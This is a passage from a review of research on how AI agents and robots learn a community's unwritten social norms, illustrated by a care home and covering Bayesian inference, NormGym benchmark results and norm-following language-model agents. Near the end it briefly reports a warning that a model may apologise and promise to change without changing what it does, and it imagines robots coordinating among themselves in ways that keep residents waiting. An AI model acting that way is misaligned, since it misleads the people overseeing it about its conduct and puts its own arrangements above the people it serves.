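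Most of these labels also describe what people do, and people may judge a machine differently. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes an experiment with the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. Participants considered the same division the most appropriate whether a person or a language model made the decision. But overall they rated the language model's decisions as less appropriate than a person's. An agent that used ratings of human behaviour to predict reactions to its own behaviour would therefore tend to overestimate people's approval.

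## Learning a community's norms from teaching and interaction, from 2022

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a new employee's first day at a care home. The employee has to find out where to walk without disturbing the residents, when they can change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. Nobody has written these rules down, but a new employee can learn most of them quickly by watching others and noticing when people object. A robot starting work there would have the same problem. An ontology would contain the rules only if its designer knew this particular home. A language model could supply the usual rules of care homes, but these may be wrong for this one, and the residents might change the television rule next month.

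The robot would need normative competence, which is the ability to learn a community's norms, including unfamiliar ones, and act on them. People could tell it the rules, or it could infer them from what people do and how others react.

### Trays in a cafeteria

An agent that learns by watching people has to separate what they want from what they think they ought to do. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) models how people do this. The model assumes that everyone in a place shares its norms but has their own desires. A diner who walks across a cafeteria to return a tray may just like tidying up, but if ten diners do it, a norm is a better explanation than ten people having the same unusual taste.

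Let N mean that the norm exists and A that a diner returns a tray. By Bayes' rule,

P(N | A) ∝ P(N) × P(A | N)

P(A | N) is an average over diners who want to return their trays anyway and diners who don't. Suppose the norm is as likely as not, 20 percent of diners want to return their trays for reasons of their own, and the chances that a diner returns a tray are as follows (all the numbers are invented):

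| | Norm exists | No norm |
|---|---|---|
| Diner wants to return the tray | 90% | 80% |
| Diner does not want to | 70% | 10% |

With a norm, the chance that a random diner returns a tray is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74. Without one, it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. After seeing one diner return a tray, an observer should therefore assign the norm a probability of

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.24) ≈ 0.76

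The probability that this diner wanted to return the tray also rises, from 0.2 to 0.35. Suppose a second diner then leaves a tray on the table, and a third scolds them. Assume the chance of a scolding is 40 percent if the norm exists and 5 percent if it doesn't.

| Event | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 |
| One diner returns a tray | 0.76 |
| A second diner leaves a tray | 0.51 |
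| A third diner objects | 0.89 |

If the third diner had watched and kept quiet, the probability would have fallen to 0.40. An observer can therefore become more confident in a norm after seeing it violated, as long as someone objects to the violation. The model also allows for some diners, here 26 percent, to break the norm, so one abandoned tray is not clear proof that there is no norm.

Tan and Ong tested the model on 200 Americans, using one story about trays and another about litter. Some participants estimated how common the norms and desires were and how they affect behaviour. The researchers put these estimates into the model and compared its conclusions with other participants' ratings. As the model predicted, participants on average thought a norm less likely to exist after a violation and more likely after someone objected. The best version of the model, in which norms also influence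 what people want, had an average correlation of 0.939 with the ratings. Two rival versions reached 0.931 and 0.905, so the experiment supports the general idea more strongly than it supports any one version.

Before they saw anyone act, many participants were certain that the norms existed. Tan and Ong therefore suggest a test in a less familiar environment, where people would have no idea what to expect.

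### Apples, a river and too many norms

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, gave this kind of inference to artificial agents. Their simulated agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly if nobody cleans the nearby river. A learner watches three experienced agents who follow five norms, such as "if you're a cleaner, clean the river when it is more than 30 percent dirty". It has a list of 68 candidate norms and updates its belief in each one, v, separately:

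new P(v) ∝ P(what the others did | v) × old P(v)

To calculate the middle term, the learner works out how the others would plan if v were the only norm. If the others walk past apples they would otherwise have eaten, the learner assigns a higher probability to a ban on eating those apples.

The learner acquired most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. It did worst on the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, which was hard, so the learner often inferred that no such obligation existed.

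The learner also accepted many norms that nobody held. By the end of a run it had found 83 percent of the real norms, but only 32 percent of the norms it had accepted were real. With five real norms, it accepted about 13, of which about four were right. Some of the extras were variants of a real norm, such as cleaning the river when it is 40 percent dirty instead of 30. Others came from coincidences. The cleaner never let the river get very dirty, so nobody moved while it was more than 55 percent dirty, and the learner inferred that moving then was banned. Similarly, a care robot that had never seen residents enter the garden in the rain might conclude that they must not.

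In another experiment, new agents that knew none of the norms replaced those that died. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, while obligations died out even when they lived for 600. A learner that knows what others want can learn from what they don't do. All six agents wanted apples, so all six provided evidence of the prohibition, whereas only the two cleaners could demonstrate the cleaner's obligation. This contrasts with the expectation in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that behaviour would reveal prescriptions better than prohibitions.

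None of these agents punished or scolded anyone. Objections would help a learner tell a norm from an accidental pattern, since nobody would object to a resident who went out in the rain. The list of 68 candidates also made the task easier than that of a new employee, who has to think of the possible rules as well as choose between them.

### Learning norms from sentences

Telling an agent the rules saves it much of this guesswork. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a program that learns norms from English sentences. It stores each norm in a frame, a record with four slots:

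| Slot | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Context | On a bus, or left open |
| Behaviour | Eating |
| Evaluation | Obligatory, optional or impermissible |
| Prevalence | Continuously, often, sometimes, rarely or never |

The program has separate slots for evaluation and prevalence, so it can store both "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal" without contradiction. This separation is close to Bicchieri's distinction between normative and empirical expectations, which NormBank's label "unexpected" blurred.

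The program parses a sentence and searches it for patterns. It treats "should", "must" and plain commands as signs that an action is obligatory, "should not" as a sign that it is impermissible, and "can" or "may" as signs that it is optional. Reading "can" as "optional" assumes that speakers are as specific as possible, so someone who thought eating on the bus was obligatory would have said so. The patterns also help the program interpret ambiguous words. It looks for a human action after "You can", so in "You can run in the park" it rules out the sense of "run" that applies to water.

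When sentences conflict, the program combines them using Dempster-Shafer theory, like the earlier library experiments but with a different rule. Each sentence puts a mass of 0.9 on one evaluation and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses of each pair of possibilities, discards the pairs that contradict each other, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Olson and Forbus give the example of an agent that receives five statements about eating on the bus. Applying the rule to them gives these intervals for the claim that eating is permitted, meaning either optional or obligatory:

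| Source | Statement | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bus driver | You may eat | [0.90, 1.00] |
| Close friend | You should not eat | [0.47, 0.53] |
| Another friend | Do not eat | [0.08, 0.09] |
| Stranger | You should eat | [0.15, 0.16] |
| Sign | You can eat | [0.52, 0.52] |

Most passengers would conclude that they may eat, because the driver and the sign represent the bus company. The program gives a stranger's statement the same weight as the driver's, but it records who said what, so a designer could weight sources differently. The final interval is also suspiciously narrow, as if the agent had investigated the matter thoroughly, when it has only heard five conflicting statements.

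The order of the statements doesn't affect the result. This avoids a problem with the library agent, whose conclusion depended on whether it saw the sign before or after the visitors. But if the bus company banned food yesterday, last year's permissions would still count in full.

In the first test, the program was given 235 sentences and had to pick out the 100 that introduce norms. The others included near misses such as "Karli yelled in the library". It found all 100 and wrongly selected four others. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned, such as how often someone cries at a funeral. The sentences were short, and the researchers had written or simplified them, so the test shows that the program can store and retrieve what people tell it in this form. Olson and Forbus say they were not testing whether the norms were desirable.

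### Karli changes her mind

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, May 2026) deals with norms that change. In its example, a woman called Karli first says, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she lets the agent tell her husband about her prescriptions, and when she has children, she says it must share her health conditions with them.

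The agent again receives sentences and stores them as frames, now with a date and without the prevalence slot. A frame can combine several conditions, so a norm can apply to whoever is Karli's husband at the time. Before the agent carries out a plan that involves her, it checks whether she permits the act. The norms can only stop a plan, so "You must share my health conditions with my children" lets the agent answer if the children ask but doesn't make it contact them, which is probably less than Karli meant.

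For private information, the agent assumes that Karli forbids whatever she has not permitted. A designer can choose the opposite default for harmless acts such as sitting down. Under the cautious default, a prohibition overrides an earlier permission if it is at least as broad. A narrower or partly overlapping prohibition also overrides the permission for the acts it covers, regardless of which Karli stated first.

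| Karli's statements | Order | What the agent concludes |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not share my medical records"; "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking" | As written | It may tell her husband about prescriptions and nothing else |
| "You must share my health conditions with my children"; "Do not share my medical records" | As written | It may not share them with anyone |
| "You may share my medical records"; "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking" | Either | It may share everything except her prescriptions with her husband |
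| "You may share my medical records"; "Do not upset my husband" | Either | It may share them unless this upsets her husband |

Governatori and Rotolo's defeasible logic requires someone to rank the conflicting rules. Here the agent determines which statement takes precedence, based on how broad each one is and when Karli made it. The researchers prove that the agent can never conclude that an act is both permissible and impermissible.

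The conclusions are consistent but may not be what Karli wants. In the second row, she may have been thinking of an employer who had just called rather than her children, and a human assistant would probably ask her. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they are estimating what a person believes from what that person says.

The researchers tested the rules in SocialBot, a program that chats with users and tells others their preferences if the norms allow it. It gave the expected answer in all 1,536 test dialogues, which covered the possible types of conflict. But they wrote both the rules and the expected answers. In one dialogue, Plato says, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates," and then, "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the expected answer is "I can't say." Many listeners would take Plato's second sentence as an exception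 for juice. Asking a few dozen people what Plato meant would have tested the rules better than adding more dialogues.

SocialBot handles only one kind of act and cannot weigh several people's wishes against each other. It also depends on someone stating the norms, which Karli's colleagues at a care home might never think to do.

### Fifty arbitrary norms

NormGym (Li et al., November 2026) tests whether language models can learn a norm that nobody states. It simulates places such as a café, a bank and a library as grids. The model controls a newcomer that has to reach a goal, such as a seat, and then leave. Five to nine scripted agents have their own goals. One hidden norm applies to all of them. Agents can physically break it, but any that do get a red X that everyone can see for one step.

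The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model cannot have learned them from text. They fall into four families:

- Access norms restrict where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave through the left door.
- Procedure norms restrict how or when they move, for instance only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms set the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation norms share out places, for example by assigning seats according to the colour of an agent's shirt.

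The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At each step it chooses a move and writes down what it believes the norm to be. The researchers then freeze this belief and test the newcomer in new situations, some in the café and some in a different place. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. An attempt succeeds only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a single violation. These are the success rates in the café:

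| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 49% | 67% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 46% | 21% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 0% | 38% | 15% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 85% | 92% | 85% | 91% |
| Best human attempts | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

Four small open models succeeded in at most 3 percent of attempts. The companies behind the three larger models had all released stronger ones by the time the paper appeared, so the scores do not represent the best that models could do at the time.

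GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its difficulty was in finding the norm rather than following it. It and Claude Opus 5 generalized what they learned reasonably well, since their success rates fell by only three or four points in unfamiliar places.

The table overstates how well people typically did because it gives only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty participants tried two norms each, from a set of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm. Li and colleagues included people mainly to show that the norms are learnable, but an average would have been a fairer comparison.

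### Learning from one's own mistakes

Li and colleagues also used another language model to judge how well each of the models' stated beliefs matched the true norm. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied.

At step 40 of one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated belief was that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. NormGym marks every violation with a red X, but over the next 56 steps other agents made 173 such moves without getting one. Any of these moves could have refuted the belief, but the model revised it only after getting a red X for its own move. An agent like Oldenburg and Tan's would have dropped the belief much sooner if the true norm was on its list. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their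 own mistakes.

The format of the evidence may explain part of this difference. According to the paper's appendix, each prompt's text mentioned any sanction the newcomer had just received, while other agents' sanctions appeared as marks in the image. Reporting both in words would show how much of the difference remains. However, the prompts did list other agents' positions in words, so the format is a weaker explanation for the 173 moves.

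A robot that learns mainly from its own violations would be poorly suited to a care home. It would have to disturb a resident to find out that it shouldn't, even if it had just watched someone else get scolded for doing so.

Li and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They compared four kinds of training:

| Training task | Success on new norms |
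|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Choose the true norm from a list | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted action | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's action is permitted | 0.0% |
| Choose permitted actions and judge others' actions | 13.7% |

Training the model to predict what is permitted both for itself and for others helped more than training it on either task alone. But the 13.7 percent success rate represents only seven successes in 51 attempts, three for each of 17 norms. Some of the gain may also come from better navigation, because the trained model reached 44 percent of its goals, up from 24 percent. Its beliefs still barely changed after it watched others. The experiment does not show how much a larger model would gain from the same training.

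### A debate with an entry requirement

In NormGym, the newcomer sees which move earned a red X. People often express disapproval less clearly, by going quiet or leaving someone out. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) tests a model with this kind of sanction. The newcomer is a small model, Gemma-3 4B, which answers difficult multiple-choice questions and can improve its answers by discussing them with two stronger models. The stronger models share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as including a star emoji or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer mostly observes at first and takes part more and more over 50 questions.

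A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten debates almost never followed the norm, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet, a much larger model. They then added a "normative module", a separate step in which a language model edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to resemble the group's past messages |
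| Infer + Edit | Writes down the norm, then edits the message to fit it |
| Contrastive | Compares accepted messages with refused ones to find the norm |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes about the norm, then revises its own guess |

The modules helped a great deal, but unevenly. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, messages followed the norm 69 percent of the time on average, compared with about 35 percent for two smaller models. Norms that required adding a symbol or a fixed phrase were easiest, with messages following them 61 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for norms that required using a word an exact number of times. Small details also affected the results more than they should have. One model using Direct Edit followed the norm of starting with the invented word "gramblix" 62 percent of the time, but only 2 percent of the time when the word was "zorbax".

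Wynn and colleagues conclude that language models need an explicit framework for reasoning about norms, but their results support a weaker claim. Direct Edit, which imitates the group without ever formulating a norm, had the best average, 61 percent. The memory-only newcomer also had less information. Its prompt encouraged it to restart the dialogue if others were unwilling to engage, but did not mention that the group had a rule. The Infer + Edit prompt included a sentence saying that some agents follow a criterion and give unhelpful answers when others do not. A newcomer with only a memory and that sentence would have been a useful comparison.

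In further experiments, the researchers gave members of the group personal habits unrelated to the norm. The better a module followed the norm, the more of these habits it copied. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module's description of the norm also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

Copying everything can be sensible when copying has no drawback and leaving something out means exclusion. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a drawback by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and introducing long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. The modules went on copying. With Gemma 4 31B, both answer accuracy and the rate of following the norm fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them to be norms, but earlier experiments found that preschoolers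 copy less when copying has a drawback. Wynn and colleagues did not test people on their task.

Indiscriminate copying may be less of a problem for stronger models. Li and colleagues gave all the scripted agents in NormGym an extra, unenforced habit and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms that it had always followed correctly. It still succeeded every time on six of them and never mistook the habit for the norm, but the habit interfered with the other two. The test also covered only norms that were easy for the model.

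### Norms without a human psychology

Comparing models with children assumes that the same concepts apply to both. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, November 2026) questions this assumption. Depending on the theory, human norms require a motive to follow and enforce them, shared intentions, or beliefs about what others believe. Language models produce their behaviour by other means, and researchers do not understand the models' internal mechanisms well enough to say which of these capacities, if any, the models have. Researchers who use a definition that requires human capacities can therefore detect norms only where human and machine psychology overlap, and that overlap may be small or nonexistent. Evan Westra and colleagues made the same argument about animals in 2024.

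Anagnou and Salge propose looking for norms in the behaviour of a group instead, with three tests:

1. Do the members' behaviours become more alike?
2. Does the pattern disappear if members can no longer reward or punish each other? A pattern that persists still counts if the group itself once maintained it in this way.
3. Do different groups in similar conditions settle on different patterns?

They apply the tests to an experiment in which language-model agents, in populations of 24, met in pairs and each chose one of ten names. Both agents gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each population settled on one name, and different populations settled on different names, so the pattern counts as a norm. A later study found that populations above a certain size always settled on the same name as each other. Those large populations fail the third test, which resembles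 Lewis's requirement that a convention have an alternative.

The patterns in NormGym would fail the second test. Its scripted agents follow the norm because their planner excludes forbidden moves, and they would still follow it if the red X had no effect on anyone. By this definition, a model that does well in NormGym has learned a rule the designers built into the agents rather than a norm the group maintains.

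This matters less if the question is whether a robot can work in a care home. The residents already have norms, and they decide whether the robot has broken one. The robot must end up treating the same acts as permitted that the residents do, however it works internally, and Li and colleagues test a simplified version of this. Anagnou and Salge agree that building human normative capacities into models is a promising route to alignment, but they object to using those capacities to define what counts as a norm among machines.

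The critique is more relevant to explanations of why models fail. The finding that models learn mainly from their own violations relies on the beliefs the models wrote down. Anagnou and Salge warn that a model may apologise and promise to change without changing what it does, so they would measure actions instead. Likewise, the name "Theory of Mind" describes the instructions in a module's prompts and is not evidence that the model represents other minds as people do.

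A care home with a dozen robots would need both kinds of test. Li and colleagues' approach could show whether each robot learns to leave the television alone during the news. The robots might also start to settle among themselves who gets the charging point, and keep residents waiting as a result. Li and colleagues' approach would not show this, but Anagnou and Salge's tests could detect it, even if the pattern had no human counterpart.
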